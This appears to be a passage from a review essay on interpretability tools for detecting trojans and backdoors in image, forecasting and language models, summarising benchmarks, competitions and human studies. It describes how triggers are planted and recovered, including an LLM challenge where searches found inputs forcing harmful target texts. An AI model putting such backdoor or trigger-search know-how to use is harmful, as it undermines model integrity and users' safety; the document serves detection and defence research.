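Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis tools "do more with less" than attribution tools, but they tested the two on different tasks. They gave each attribution method a photograph containing the trigger and measured how well the pixels it marked correlated with the patch's location. For synthesis, they gave each method the target label and measured how often people correctly recognised an object or style in the resulting images. These two measures have no common scale, so they can't show how much better either approach is. The study also tested attribution only on patch trojans.

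Nobody tried to identify a trigger from the attribution maps. It would probably have been easy, since anyone shown a set of photographs with smileys on them, all labelled "bullfrog", could identify the trigger without a map. The researchers acknowledge that someone who already has such data may do as well by examining it directly as by using an interpretability tool.

Unlike attribution, synthesis can start without such photographs, because the two methods need different inputs. The experiment measures how useful synthesis is when those photographs are unavailable, not whether it works better than attribution.

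Synthesis did best on the natural-feature trojans, where the need for it is least clear because triggers such as forks and apples appear in ordinary photographs. ImageNet has 50,000 validation photographs, and if forks are as common there as among the relabelled training images, about 33 contain one. At a success rate of 30.8%, the network would label about ten of those as cicadas. Someone looking through the photographs wrongly labelled "cicada" would have a good chance of noticing the forks. The survey compared synthesis only with random guessing, so we don't know whether it would have beaten this check. For patch triggers, which ordinary photographs don't contain, the best single method was the CPPN picture of the class output, at 62%.

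The survey also made the task easier than a real search. The researchers specified which label to investigate with each method, while an inspector would have 1,000 labels to go through. People chose from eight options, one of which was always right. Casper and colleagues point out that networks tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations, so real faults may be harder to find. They add that 12 trojans of three types don't cover everything that can go wrong, that the results may depend on how they designed the survey, and that it isn't clear how much a poor score should count against a tool.

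### The SaTML 2024 competition

The researchers next invited others to do better in a competition at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The competition ran from September 2023 to March 2024. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the organisers' results page, lists a $4,000 prize for beating 49% in the same kind of survey. Entrants submitted ten images or captions for each of the 12 trojans. The 2023 study had published the triggers, so entrants could check how well a method worked while they developed it.

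The second challenge is the cleaner test. Entrants could use any means to identify four more natural-feature trojans in the network, which the researchers had kept secret. They had one guess per trojan and no list of options. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

A search for inputs that the network labels "drum" tends to find drums rather than the planted fault. This was the main difficulty, and the entries dealt with it in different ways.

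RFLA-Gen2, which won the first challenge and set a record, builds on the 2023 generator variant. It trains the generator to make patches that produce the target label, while penalising any resemblance to the target class. It also compares the trojaned network with a clean one. A trojan that makes the network label images containing a fork as cicadas may also lead it to confuse cicadas with other things that look like forks. If the clean network doesn't confuse these classes, the confusion is a clue to the trigger, and RFLA-Gen2 favours patches that the trojaned network assigns to one of the confused classes.

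FEUD, or "Feature Embeddings Using Diffusion", came second. It makes a rough patch by gradient ascent, again penalising resemblance to the target class. A CLIP-based captioner then describes the patch, and a diffusion model redraws it to match the description. For the fork, the caption was "there is a fork that is sitting on a plate with a fork". For the jaguar style, the caption described a dog standing in the grass with a toy. That trojan's target label is a breed of dog, so the patch resembled the target class despite the penalty.

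TextCAVs, in third place, synthesises no input at all. Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, score words instead. A linear layer converts CLIP's list of numbers for a word such as "fork" into a direction v in the activations of the network under study. To train the linear layer, they run photographs through both networks and have it predict one network's activations from the other's. It can then convert words too, because CLIP represents images and text in the same space. The network's sensitivity to a word c for a class k is

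S = wₖ · v_c

where wₖ is the list of weights from the last inner layer to the class output. Testing another word takes almost no computing.

Since "insect" will score highly for "cicada" with or without a trojan, the competition entry subtracted the clean network's score from the trojaned network's. In a simplified example, the last inner layer has only two neurons, and the directions for "fork" and "wing" are (2, 0) and (0, 2). The weights for "cicada" are (2, 3) in the trojaned network and (−1, 3) in the clean one. "Wing" then scores 6 in both networks, while "fork" scores 4 in the trojaned network and −2 in the clean one. Subtracting gives 6 for "fork" and 0 for "wing", even though "wing" scores higher in the trojaned network.

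Prototype Generation finished fourth. Besides changing the objective as described earlier, Tagade and Rumbelow rewarded differences between the images, hoping that one would show the trigger. They report that the images still tended to show the class's natural features instead, and that this may make the method hard to use for finding trojans at scale. A fifth entrant used SNAFUE only for the secret trojans.

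| Entry | Place in the survey | Spoon (lawn mower) | Carrot (drum) | Chair (coho salmon) | Potted plant (punching bag) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | 1 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot | 4 |
| FEUD | 2 | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant | 3 |
| TextCAVs | 3 | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant | 4 |
| Prototype Generation | 4 | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree | 3 |
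| SNAFUE | – | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves | 1 |

The headings give the target label in brackets. Nobody is likely to guess that a chair makes a network label an image "coho salmon", so even three correct answers out of four are good evidence that a method worked. Several of the wrong answers show the difficulty with ordinary features. Barrels and baskets can look like drums, and boxing gloves go with punching bags. Stronger trojans don't seem to have been much easier to find. Four of the five entrants found the chair, which had the lowest success rate of the four trojans (17.6%), and three found the potted plant, which had the highest (40%).

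The methods also rank differently in the two challenges. Prototype Generation had the lowest survey score of the four methods, yet its inventors identified three secret triggers with it. In the 2023 survey, 77% of people picked the correct natural-feature triggers from SNAFUE's images, but without a list of options, its user found only one of the four secret triggers. This suggests that picking a trigger from eight options is a poor test of whether people can name it. However, one person's guesses are weak evidence about SNAFUE, and experts using their own tool are hardly comparable with contractors who see ten images.

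Only the two entries with a perfect score used a clean network, which none of the nine methods in 2023 had done. This makes the comparison between the old and new records uneven. A clean copy may be available when somebody has tampered with a well-known public model, but none exists when the network picked up the fault in its original training.

In the competition report, Casper and colleagues say that between the 2023 study and the competition, people had found all the patch and natural-feature triggers using one method or another. People had still not found the style triggers.

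### Later tests and reports

Nicolson and colleagues then tested TextCAVs on chest X-rays. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise several conditions, after removing from its training data every patient who had a collapsed lung but no medical device, such as a tube or a pacemaker. The network could then use the device as a sign of a collapsed lung. They ranked 5,000 sentences from doctors' reports by how sensitive the network was to them. Of the top 50 for a collapsed lung, 44 mentioned devices, compared with 13 for a network trained on the full data. A doctor could have noticed the problem without the second network, because hardly any of the 50 sentences described a collapsed lung. But TextCAVs can only rank words or sentences that someone gives it, and these reports already mentioned tubes and pacemakers. The method is less useful for a fault that nobody has thought to describe.

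*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on trojans, lists FEUD's score for each trojan in the competition's survey. FEUD scored 92% on the clownfish and 88% on the sandwich, but 3% on the apple and between 5% and 27% on the style triggers. Its average over the 12 trojans was about 45%, slightly below the 49% scored by the best single method in the 2023 study. FEUD came second in the competition, so only the winner can have beaten 49%. Nobody appears to have published a higher survey score since the competition.

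The same programme held contests on a different task, detecting whether a network contained a trojan at all. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion, the family of methods that includes TABOR, arguably the most successful approach in those contests, especially as the models grew larger. People in the 2023 survey had learned almost nothing from TABOR's images, but a detector can use a trigger that looks like noise, as long as it reliably changes the label. Reese and colleagues say that triggers recovered this way often have no identifiable features, which makes the network harder to repair, and they developed FEUD to make such triggers recognisable.

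## Do the results hold in other tests and for faults nobody planted?

The 12-trojan benchmark tested attribution and synthesis on different tasks, so it couldn't rank them. In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) used the same photographs and scoring for both kinds of method. They tested whether pictures made from a faulty network look different from pictures made from normal ones.

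### Telling faulty networks from normal ones

Their normal networks were 12 ResNet-50s, trained on ImageNet with the same settings but different random seeds. They compared these with 24 unusual ResNet-50s. Ten were trained in a drastically different way, for example on very noisy images, which usually lowered their accuracy on ordinary photographs. Most of the other 14 had faults that an ordinary accuracy test would miss. Six of the 14 had trojans, also called backdoors. Four were trained on photographs with the class number printed in the corner, three were trained without one of the 1,000 classes, and one was trained on photographs with blurred faces.

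The synthesis method, Caricatures, records a layer's activations f(x) for a photograph x and searches for the picture x′ that maximises f(x′)·f(x). The result exaggerates whatever the layer responds to in the photograph. The four attribution methods were integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and guided Grad-CAM.

Each network received an anomaly score for each photograph:

A = (average distance from its picture to the normal networks' pictures) / (average distance between the normal networks' pictures)

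The distance measure agrees well with people's judgements of similarity. If the normal networks' pictures differ from one another by 0.2 on average, and the suspect network's picture differs from them by 0.3, the score is 1.5. A method counted as detecting a suspect network if that network's average score over 50 ordinary photographs was higher than every normal network's.

| Method | Drastic changes (10) | Backdoors (6) | Printed class numbers (4) | Missing class (3) | Blurred faces (1) |
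|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caricatures | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Neither kind of method was better overall. Caricatures detected all six backdoors from photographs without a trigger, but integrated gradients did much better on the printed class numbers. The counts depend on the distance measure. With two others, Caricatures detected five or six of the backdoors, and guided backpropagation detected one to five.

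An inspector can infer from a high score that a network is unusual, but not that it has a trigger or what the trigger looks like. For half of the backdoored networks, 30% to 50% of the training data contained the trigger, which could have changed those networks in many ways.

In another test, Denain and Steinhardt mixed 40 ordinary images with 40 on which the network behaved abnormally, such as photographs containing the trigger. They measured how often a random abnormal image had a higher anomaly score than a random ordinary one; guessing would give 50%. For the backdoors, the attribution methods scored 94% to 100%. Caricatures scored 69% to 93% at the deepest of seven layers and 37% to 80% at the others. Attribution was therefore better at picking out images with the trigger, but someone looking for an unknown trigger doesn't have such images.

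Denain and Steinhardt designed these tests to be easy and therefore put more weight on the failures than on the successes. An inspector will rarely have a dozen normal copies of a model that differ only in their random seed. Caricatures start from a photograph, so the results provide little evidence about synthesis from scratch.

### When nobody knows which fault to look for

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested attribution, but not synthesis, on several kinds of fault. They trained one network to tell birds from dogs using pictures in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network then correctly sorted 97% of backgrounds without animals, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds. The attribution maps also highlighted the backgrounds.

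Other faults barely affected the maps. The researchers swapped the labels of 10% of the training pictures and looked at the maps for those pictures. On a scale where identical images score 1, these maps scored 0.73 to 0.99 for similarity to the maps from a network trained with the right labels. The researchers also replaced the weights of VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, with random numbers, starting from the last layer. Several methods, including guided backpropagation, produced nearly the same maps as before. A map that doesn't change when the last layers are random can't reveal a fault in those layers.

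The researchers also asked 54 people to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was ready to sell, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The classifier that relied on backgrounds got median ratings of 2 or 3, depending on the attribution method, compared with 3 or 4 for a normal one. People rejected the classifiers with wrong labels or random weights more firmly, but mainly because they could see the predictions were wrong.

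In that study, the researchers knew which fault to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when the user doesn't, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. In one task, networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays. They pasted a hospital tag onto the training X-rays for one of the five age groups, pre-puberty, so that the network could use the tag instead of the bones. They counted a network as relying on the tag if adding it to other X-rays changed more than 85% of the predictions to pre-puberty.

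For X-rays with the tag, this network's maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag. But maps from a normal network that didn't use the tag still scored 0.46 to 0.61. Someone who saw the tag highlighted could therefore easily conclude that a network used the tag when it didn't.

For X-rays without the tag, the researchers conclude that the maps don't reveal the problem, but their numbers are less clear. With three of the four attribution methods, the maps from the faulty network and a normal one had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the researchers' own rule of thumb. This difference is hard to interpret without a comparison between two normal networks. The anomaly score in *Auditing Visualizations* avoids this problem by dividing by the differences between normal networks.

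Attribution worked poorly on a blurred background even when the researchers knew to look for it. In the 12-trojan benchmark, synthesis also failed on triggers that changed the style of the whole photograph. Faults without a distinct object or shape seem hard for both approaches.

Adebayo and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people, again using a dog-breed classifier. People who weren't warned about possible false cues gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 3 when they saw any of three kinds of explanation, and 4 when they saw only its predictions. Among those who were warned, only people using TCAV clearly rejected the classifier, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how sensitive a network is to a concept the user supplies. Like TextCAVs, it requires somebody to think of the right concept first.

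*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the false cue is unknown, and concludes, more optimistically, that some types may be effective. These studies didn't test synthesis, so they don't show that it would have done better.

### Triggers that work but that nobody planted

In the Trojan Detection Challenge at the 2023 NeurIPS conference, entrants tried to recover triggers from language models. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) report in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* that the organisers trained a model to produce 100 harmful target texts, each in response to any of ten triggers. Entrants received all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80 with full access to the model's weights.

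The organisers scored how closely the model's output matched the target when it received an entrant's trigger. They also scored recall, meaning how closely the wording of the entrant's triggers matched that of the planted ones. The winning team, using a version of GCG, scored 0.987 for output and 0.167 for recall. Random sentences resembling the known triggers would have scored 0.14 to 0.17 for recall, because they share some words with the planted triggers by chance. The winners could make the model produce almost any of the target texts, but had learned practically nothing about the planted triggers.

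The two-pixel unit from earlier shows how this can happen. The unit computes 3a + b. Suppose the network misbehaves whenever the result reaches 5, and somebody plants the trigger (1, 2), which gives exactly 5. A search for the smallest picture that reaches 5 instead finds (1.5, 0.5), which causes the same misbehavior but looks quite different. Nothing in the unit distinguishes the planted picture from the others that reach 5.

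Language models allow far more alternatives. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. If only one in 10³⁰ of them produced a given target, about 10¹⁷ would still work. Planting a trojan trains the model to produce the target after the chosen triggers, but other text may produce it too.

Maloyan and colleagues report direct evidence of this. A search started from a planted trigger could often find a nearby text that did better on the objective, so the planted trigger wasn't a local maximum. The organisers tried to fix this in the models for the final phase but only partly succeeded. One team, whose members later developed EPO, also found that a search went much faster if it started from a trigger for a completely different target. Planting the trojans may have made the model easier to steer in general.

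Whether this matters depends on the searcher's goal. Any working trigger proves that the model can produce the harmful text, but checking old records for signs that an attacker used the trojan requires the trigger the attacker planted. A prior helps only if it favours the same sort of input as the attacker did, as the image generators did in the 12-trojan benchmark.

### A competition where recovery worked

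Entrants came much closer to the planted triggers in a European Space Agency competition that ran from May to August 2025. Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*, describe 45 models that forecast three channels of measurements from a spacecraft. The organisers made them by retraining a clean model so that a particular pattern in the recent measurements would reappear in the forecast. If X is the recent measurements, T the trigger and f the model, then

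f(X + T) ≈ f(X) + T

The score was the average error in the recovered pattern, ranging from 0 (perfect) to 1. An answer of all zeros scored 0.173, the organisers' own method 0.150 and the winner 0.044. Only about half of the 217 teams did better than the all-zeros answer.

This trojan made the trigger itself reappear in the forecast, whereas in the language-model challenge a harmful text didn't have to resemble its trigger. A pattern that changed the forecast without reappearing in it was therefore probably wrong. The winner used this to refine each guess δ, repeatedly replacing it with the change it caused, f(X + δ) − f(X). For instance, a pulse of height 0.03 might change the forecast by 0.04, and a pulse of 0.04 might change it by 0.046, with the guesses settling near the true height of 0.05.

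It also helped that entrants knew how long the triggers were and had the clean model for comparison. Most triggers had simple shapes, and the winner began with 35 shapes that a person might plausibly choose. However, one trigger was a random oscillation that nobody could have guessed, and a few of the top teams recovered it accurately. The second-place team struggled with it, mainly because they smoothed their answers at the end, which removed noise from other triggers but also part of this one.

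Even in this competition, more than one pattern could produce a similar response. For a trigger shaped like a short burst of waves, the model responded similarly if the burst came slightly earlier or later, and all three top teams got its position slightly wrong. The organisers had avoided triggers for which this ambiguity would be a serious problem.

They had also included one model with no trigger. The second-placed team entered zeros for it by hand because their search never settled on an answer. A search can return its best attempt even when there is nothing to find, so an inspector also needs a way to decide whether a model is clean.

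Kotowski and colleagues doubt that the winning methods would scale to triggers of unknown length or to more complicated responses. The winner's program took more than 13 hours for the 45 models.

The US intelligence programme on trojans covered a much wider range of models, and its final report is also cautious about scaling. Reese and colleagues found that a detection method that works on images often fails on language, and that adapting one took a lot of work. The main alternative to trigger inversion, looking for statistical oddities in the weights without running any inputs, was fast but worked best on small models when the inspector had others to compare them with. They consider traditional detection methods obsolete for today's large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be as subtle as an abstract idea. They say that nobody can yet remove a trojan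 and be certain that the model is clean.

### Faults that nobody planted

In 2015, Mordvintsev and colleagues synthesised images of dumbbells that had an arm attached. This is probably the best-known fault that synthesis has suggested, but they reported no test on real photographs. The images suggest that an arm raises the dumbbell score, but not that the network would fail to recognise a dumbbell lying on the floor. One could test this by comparing the scores of photographs with and without an arm, or by erasing the arm from a photograph. Nguyen and colleagues did the equivalent for their captioning network when they erased a bird from its branch and still got a caption about a bird.

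In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues went further in testing their guesses. An activation atlas maps the combinations of neurons that a network uses. To make one for a layer of InceptionV1, they ran a million ImageNet photographs through the network and recorded the layer's activations at one random position in each. They arranged these activations on a flat map, with similar ones close together, and divided the map into a grid. For each cell, they averaged the activations and synthesised a picture that would produce the average. They also estimated which class each cell supported most by multiplying its activations by the gradient of the class score.

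An atlas can also show what separates two similar classes. One of the cells that favoured "wok" over "frying pan" looked like noodles, which suggested that noodles might make the network classify a frying pan as a wok. OpenAI, which did the work with Google, reports that pasting a picture of noodles into the corner of frying-pan photographs fooled the network 45% of the time.

In another comparison, one cell for "great white shark" resembled a baseball, apparently because the network used the same feature for red stitching and for a shark's teeth and pink mouth. When the researchers added a small baseball to a photograph of a grey whale, the network labelled the image a great white shark. When they made the ball bigger, the label changed to "baseball". In a further comparison, the network seemed to use its features for steam locomotives to recognise scuba divers' air tanks.

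The noodles and the baseball are different kinds of fault. Noodles go with woks, and the researchers suspect that the training photographs showed them together more often than noodles and frying pans. Someone could have found this pattern by looking through the photographs. Sharks and baseballs presumably don't appear together, so someone looking only at the photographs would have no reason to suspect a connection.

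Carter and colleagues then tried dozens of pasted pictures, each on 1,000 training photographs. On average, the pictures produced the intended label about two times in five, or about half the time with the best corner and size for each photograph. According to OpenAI, some worked as often as 93% of the time. For comparison, the researchers also pasted patches of random noise, because covering part of a frying pan could by itself change the label.

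These tests confirm the faults in real photographs, but they don't show how reliably an atlas finds faults. The researchers say that not every pair of classes leads to a working patch, that many of the pictures in an atlas have no such effect, and that they tested only one network. They think another approach would be better for a systematic search. Besides synthesis, the atlas needed a million photographs and a form of attribution to link each cell to a class. Without a full list of InceptionV1's faults, nobody can say what share the method would find.

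There are few cases from 2025 or 2026 in which researchers used a synthesised input to find an unplanted fault and then confirmed it on real data. In their 2026 report, Reese and colleagues describe natural trojans, which are shortcuts that a network learns from ordinary training data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker may be able to exploit one just like a planted trojan, and Reese and colleagues say that some of the programme's methods can help find and fix such flaws. In language models, the closest recent results correct people's descriptions of features, and don't identify faults in the models themselves. For example, a feature described as representing recent celebrities was found in 2025 to respond more strongly to famous people from the past.

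## Do synthesised images help people predict a unit's response?

To test whether a synthesised image describes a unit, researchers can show it to people and ask them to predict how the unit will respond to a new input. Borowski and colleagues were the first to run this test on units inside a network, and the results surprised them.

### The forward-prediction task

In a forward prediction task, people predict a network's response from its input. Suppose the unit is a channel halfway up InceptionV1. A participant sees nine reference images that activate the channel strongly on one side of a screen, and nine that activate it weakly on the other. Two new photographs, called queries, appear in the middle. One activates the channel strongly and the other weakly. The participant has to pick the one that activates the channel strongly and say how sure they are. Someone guessing would be right 50%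 of the time.

The references were images synthesised with Olah and colleagues' 2017 method in some trials and dataset examples in others. Borowski and colleagues had included the dataset examples only as a simple baseline. The first experiment had ten participants, all familiar with convolutional networks, and covered 45 channels. People chose correctly 82% of the time with synthesised images and 92% with dataset examples. Without references, they did little better than chance. People were also more confident with dataset examples than with synthesised images, and gave correct answers 3.7 seconds sooner on average.

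A second experiment had 23 participants, ten of them experts, and covered 80 channels. The experts did no better than the lay people, although only a fairly large difference would have been detectable with groups this small. With a single strongly activating reference image, participants were right 65% of the time if it was synthesised and 73% if it was a photograph. With nine strong and nine weak references, as in the first experiment, they were right 72% of the time with synthesised images and 91% with photographs. The score for synthesised images was ten points lower than in the first experiment, while the score for photographs hardly changed.

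Critics had suspected that published pictures come from units that are unusually easy to interpret. To check this, Borowski and colleagues included nine channels picked by hand for their clear pictures. People did only slightly better on these than on random channels, and dataset examples still helped them more than synthesised images did.

The averages don't reflect some large differences between channels. For one channel, four of the ten participants were right with synthesised images and nine with dataset examples. For another, the numbers were reversed. Ten answers per channel is not many, but a researcher who looks at both kinds of image may sometimes learn from one what the other doesn't show.

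### Choices that favour high scores

Borowski and colleagues wanted to know how helpful the images could be at best, so they made the task easy. They ranked 50,000 photographs by how strongly each activated the channel, then took the weak query from the bottom 20 and the strong one from around hundredth place. Most photographs a network processes lie far from either extreme, and the 82% score doesn't measure how well people would do on those.

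The weakly activating references helped too. Several participants said they relied on them. Anyone who can identify the weak query gets the right answer without knowing what activates the channel. The researchers also measured activations before ReLU turned the negative ones into zeros, so some of what people used to answer correctly may make no difference to the rest of the network.

The researchers also used the settings from 2017 for every channel, which they suspect made some synthesised images worse than necessary. For one early channel, the dataset examples clearly showed that the direction of stripes mattered, but the synthesised images didn't, even though early channels ought to be the easiest to visualise.

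The synthesised images also activated their channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the search early, when activation reached the level of the photographs. The resulting images had little contrast and hardly any recognisable features, so there was no easy way to match the activations of the two kinds of reference image.

Finally, people can do well at this task without knowing what causes the response. If the strong references and one of the queries all show a bird on a branch, you can pick that query without knowing whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch, so forward prediction doesn't measure whether synthesised images help people tell the two apart.

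### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Several reviewers and listeners raised this point about the first study, so the same group designed a second. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) reasoned that someone who knows what causes a response should be able to predict how it changes when part of the image disappears.

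The experimenters took a photograph that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a plain square covering 16% of the picture. They put the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy, and where the activation stayed highest in the other. Participants had to say which copy activated the channel more. If the channel responds to a dog's head, for example, the right answer is the copy in which the head is visible.

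The experiment used 18 channels and five groups of 50 people, recruited online. Each group saw a different kind of reference:

- synthesised images
- dataset examples
- five dataset examples and four synthesised images
- dataset examples with everything blurred except the patch that activated the channel most
- no references

The group with synthesised images was right 67% of the time. The groups with other reference images scored between 66% and 67%, and the group with none scored 60%. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only one to six percentage points higher than the online participants.

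Barez and colleagues define the utility of an explanation as the rate of correct predictions with it minus the rate without it. By that definition, the synthesised images had a utility of seven percentage points, and the dataset examples had about the same. The margins of error were three to five points for each group, so the study could have missed a real difference of around five points between the two, in either direction.

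Simple rules that ignore the channel did nearly as well. Always choosing the copy in which the square hid the less varied part of the picture, such as blue sky, was right 63% of the time. Three of the researchers also judged which copy left more of the main object visible, without any information about the channel. They averaged 63%, and their majority verdict was right 70% of the time, though a majority of three has an advantage over one person.

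Zimmermann and colleagues also repeated the original forward-prediction task online, with 130 people for each kind of reference, to check that online participants gave usable answers. The table compares all these results.

| Test on InceptionV1 | Synthesised images | Dataset examples | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward prediction, first experiment | 82% | 92% | Near 50% |
| Forward prediction, second experiment, nine strong and nine weak references | 72% | 91% | Not tested |
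| Forward prediction, second experiment, one strong reference | 65% | 73% | Not tested |
| Forward prediction, repeated online | 65% | 84% | Not tested |
| Covering part of the image | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

The gap was 19 points in both later tests with a full set of references, larger than the ten points people usually quote from the first experiment.

### Nine networks and harder questions

These results all come from one network from 2014. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) ran the forward-prediction task on nine networks, with 84 random units from each and about 30 people per unit. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million photographs and others on 400 million.

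The results didn't show that larger networks are easier to understand. With dataset examples, people scored around 80% for all nine networks, and none was easier than InceptionV1. Scores were slightly lower for the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers. The researchers had hoped larger networks would be easier because they have more units, and so might be able to give each feature a unit of its own.

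Dataset examples helped people more than synthesised images on every network where the researchers tested both. They didn't test synthesised images for the two vision transformers because they found no justifiable way to make them. They did test both on a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, the kind of network from which Engstrom and colleagues had got recognisable pictures without any constraints. Synthesised images from this network helped people significantly more than those from an ordinary ResNet-50, so the improvement Engstrom and colleagues saw in their pictures was real, but dataset examples were still far more helpful.

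People were also poor at noticing when synthesised images had misled them. Confident answers were correct more often than hesitant ones for almost all the networks when people saw dataset examples, but for two networks at most when they saw synthesised images. A researcher who feels sure about what a synthesised image shows may be no more likely to be right than one who has doubts.

The researchers then made the task harder for two of the networks, ResNet-50 and a version trained with CLIP. They kept the same references but chose less extreme queries, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Although a photograph at that level still activates the unit more than 99% of photographs do, people's accuracy fell almost to chance with synthesised images and also dropped sharply with dataset examples.

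People could use a synthesised image to recognise photographs near the very top of the ranking, but not ones that merely made the top 1%. This is probably the strongest evidence against the idea that a synthesised image describes a unit. One possible explanation is that moderately activating photographs belong to a separate group, which the reference images don't represent. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for such groups and found that the distribution of activations has a single peak and tapers off smoothly. That makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a unit can respond strongly to one thing and weakly to another without producing two peaks. The tennis feature described earlier, which responded strongly to balls and weakly to courts, shows how this might happen.

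The way they made the synthesised images may also have lowered the scores. For each unit, they made the nine images as different from one another as possible, while requiring each to activate the unit at least as strongly as the best photograph. They used the same rule for every network, but settings chosen to make the images easier to read might have given better pictures.

### Replacing people with a similarity score

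Testing every unit of InceptionV1 this way would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with a program that uses DreamSim, a model trained to predict how similar two images look to people.

Call the strong and weak references E⁺ and E⁻, and the strong and weak queries q⁺ and q⁻. The program computes s(q, E), the average similarity of a query to a set of references, and estimates the probability of a correct answer as

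p = σ( α [ (s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)) − (s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)) ] )

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and the constant α sets how quickly the probability rises. Suppose the strong query has a similarity of 0.50 to the strong references and 0.30 to the weak ones, a difference of 0.20. For the weak query, the similarities are 0.35 and 0.40, a difference of −0.05. The bracket is then 0.25, and if α is 8, the probability is about 88%. The unit's score is the average probability over 20 such trials.

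The researchers set α using 5% of the units from the 2023 study. Across all the units in that study, the program's scores correlated at 0.80 with people's scores. Since each human score comes from only about 30 answers, even a perfect predictor would have reached only about 0.82. The researchers then used the program to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two networks. The scores of 236 new participants were close to the predictions, which averaged 99% for the easy units and about 60% for the hard ones.

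The program let them compare more than 70 million units from 835 networks. More accurate networks tended to have lower scores, which supports the 2023 finding on a far larger scale. But the main comparison used dataset examples, because people do best with them, so it provides little evidence about whether synthesised images also become less helpful in more accurate networks.

The program succeeds even though its formula uses nothing from the network under study once the images have been chosen. How well people do on a unit depends almost entirely on how much the correct query looks like the strong references, so people may be matching appearances without forming any idea of what the unit detects.

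*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes other automatic measures, including one for how easily people can see a common theme in a unit's example images. Its user studies compare these measures with human perception. People who see a theme may still fail to predict the unit's response, because the theme may only accompany the feature the unit responds to.

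### Human tests of MACO and VITAL

All the synthesised images in these experiments came from versions of the 2017 method. Newer methods that rely more on real photographs produce more recognisable pictures, which might help people more.

Fel and colleagues used the covering task from 2021 to evaluate MACO, which fixes the strength of each wave in the picture at its average in photographs. Görgün and colleagues later followed the same protocol to compare MACO with VITAL, which matches the activations of real images. Their 42 participants judged four class outputs and nine inner units of a ResNet-50.

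| Method | Correct, class outputs | Correct, inner units |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | Not available |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| 2017 recipe | 90.5% | 87.3% |

DeepInversion is another method that uses statistics of real images, but it can draw only classes.

VITAL came first or joint first in both columns, but the differences are based on few answers. For inner units, the percentages are consistent with 126 answers per method, of which 120 were correct with VITAL's images and 112 with MACO's. This gap of eight could be due to chance. For class outputs, the percentages are consistent with 42 answers per method, and VITAL and MACO differ by three correct answers.

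The 2017 recipe scored 67% in the 2021 study and 87% in Görgün and colleagues' study. The recipe can hardly have improved that much, so the newer study probably used easier units or photographs. Görgün and colleagues report no group that saw dataset examples and none that saw no references, so we can't tell whether VITAL would have beaten the photographs it starts from, or how much its images helped. They added about ten points if people could have scored 85% without them by keeping the main object visible, but 35 if people would have scored 60%.

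In a separate study, 58 people rated pictures from 1 to 5 and described some in their own words. They gave high ratings to VITAL's pictures far more often than to those of the other methods. This was true both when they compared class pictures with the class name and when they compared pictures of inner units with the image patches that activate those units most. The second comparison gives VITAL an advantage, because it builds its pictures to match the statistics of such patches.

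The written descriptions are better evidence, because nobody had told the participants what the picture was supposed to show. A language model measured how close each description's meaning was to the class name. The median similarity was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods. This shows that people can recognise a class in VITAL's pictures, but not which parts of the picture ResNet-50 uses, and that was the original objection to methods that borrow from photographs.

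### Do dataset examples win because they resemble the queries?

In forward prediction, the dataset examples and the queries are photographs from the same collection, and the strongly activating examples and queries rank close together by activation. They share lighting, layout and backgrounds. A synthesised image shares none of these with the queries, so people have to work out what it depicts before they can compare it with them. Dataset examples may therefore lead to better predictions because they look like the correct query, even if they reveal less about the unit.

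The automatic score supports this objection, since visual similarity alone predicts how well people do. The comparison between the two online experiments also supports it. In forward prediction, people scored 84% with dataset examples and 65% with synthesised images. Dataset examples had no such advantage in the covering task, where both queries are copies of one photograph, so a general resemblance to the references can't help anyone choose between them. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the covering task was harder for everyone, and hard tasks tend to shrink any difference.

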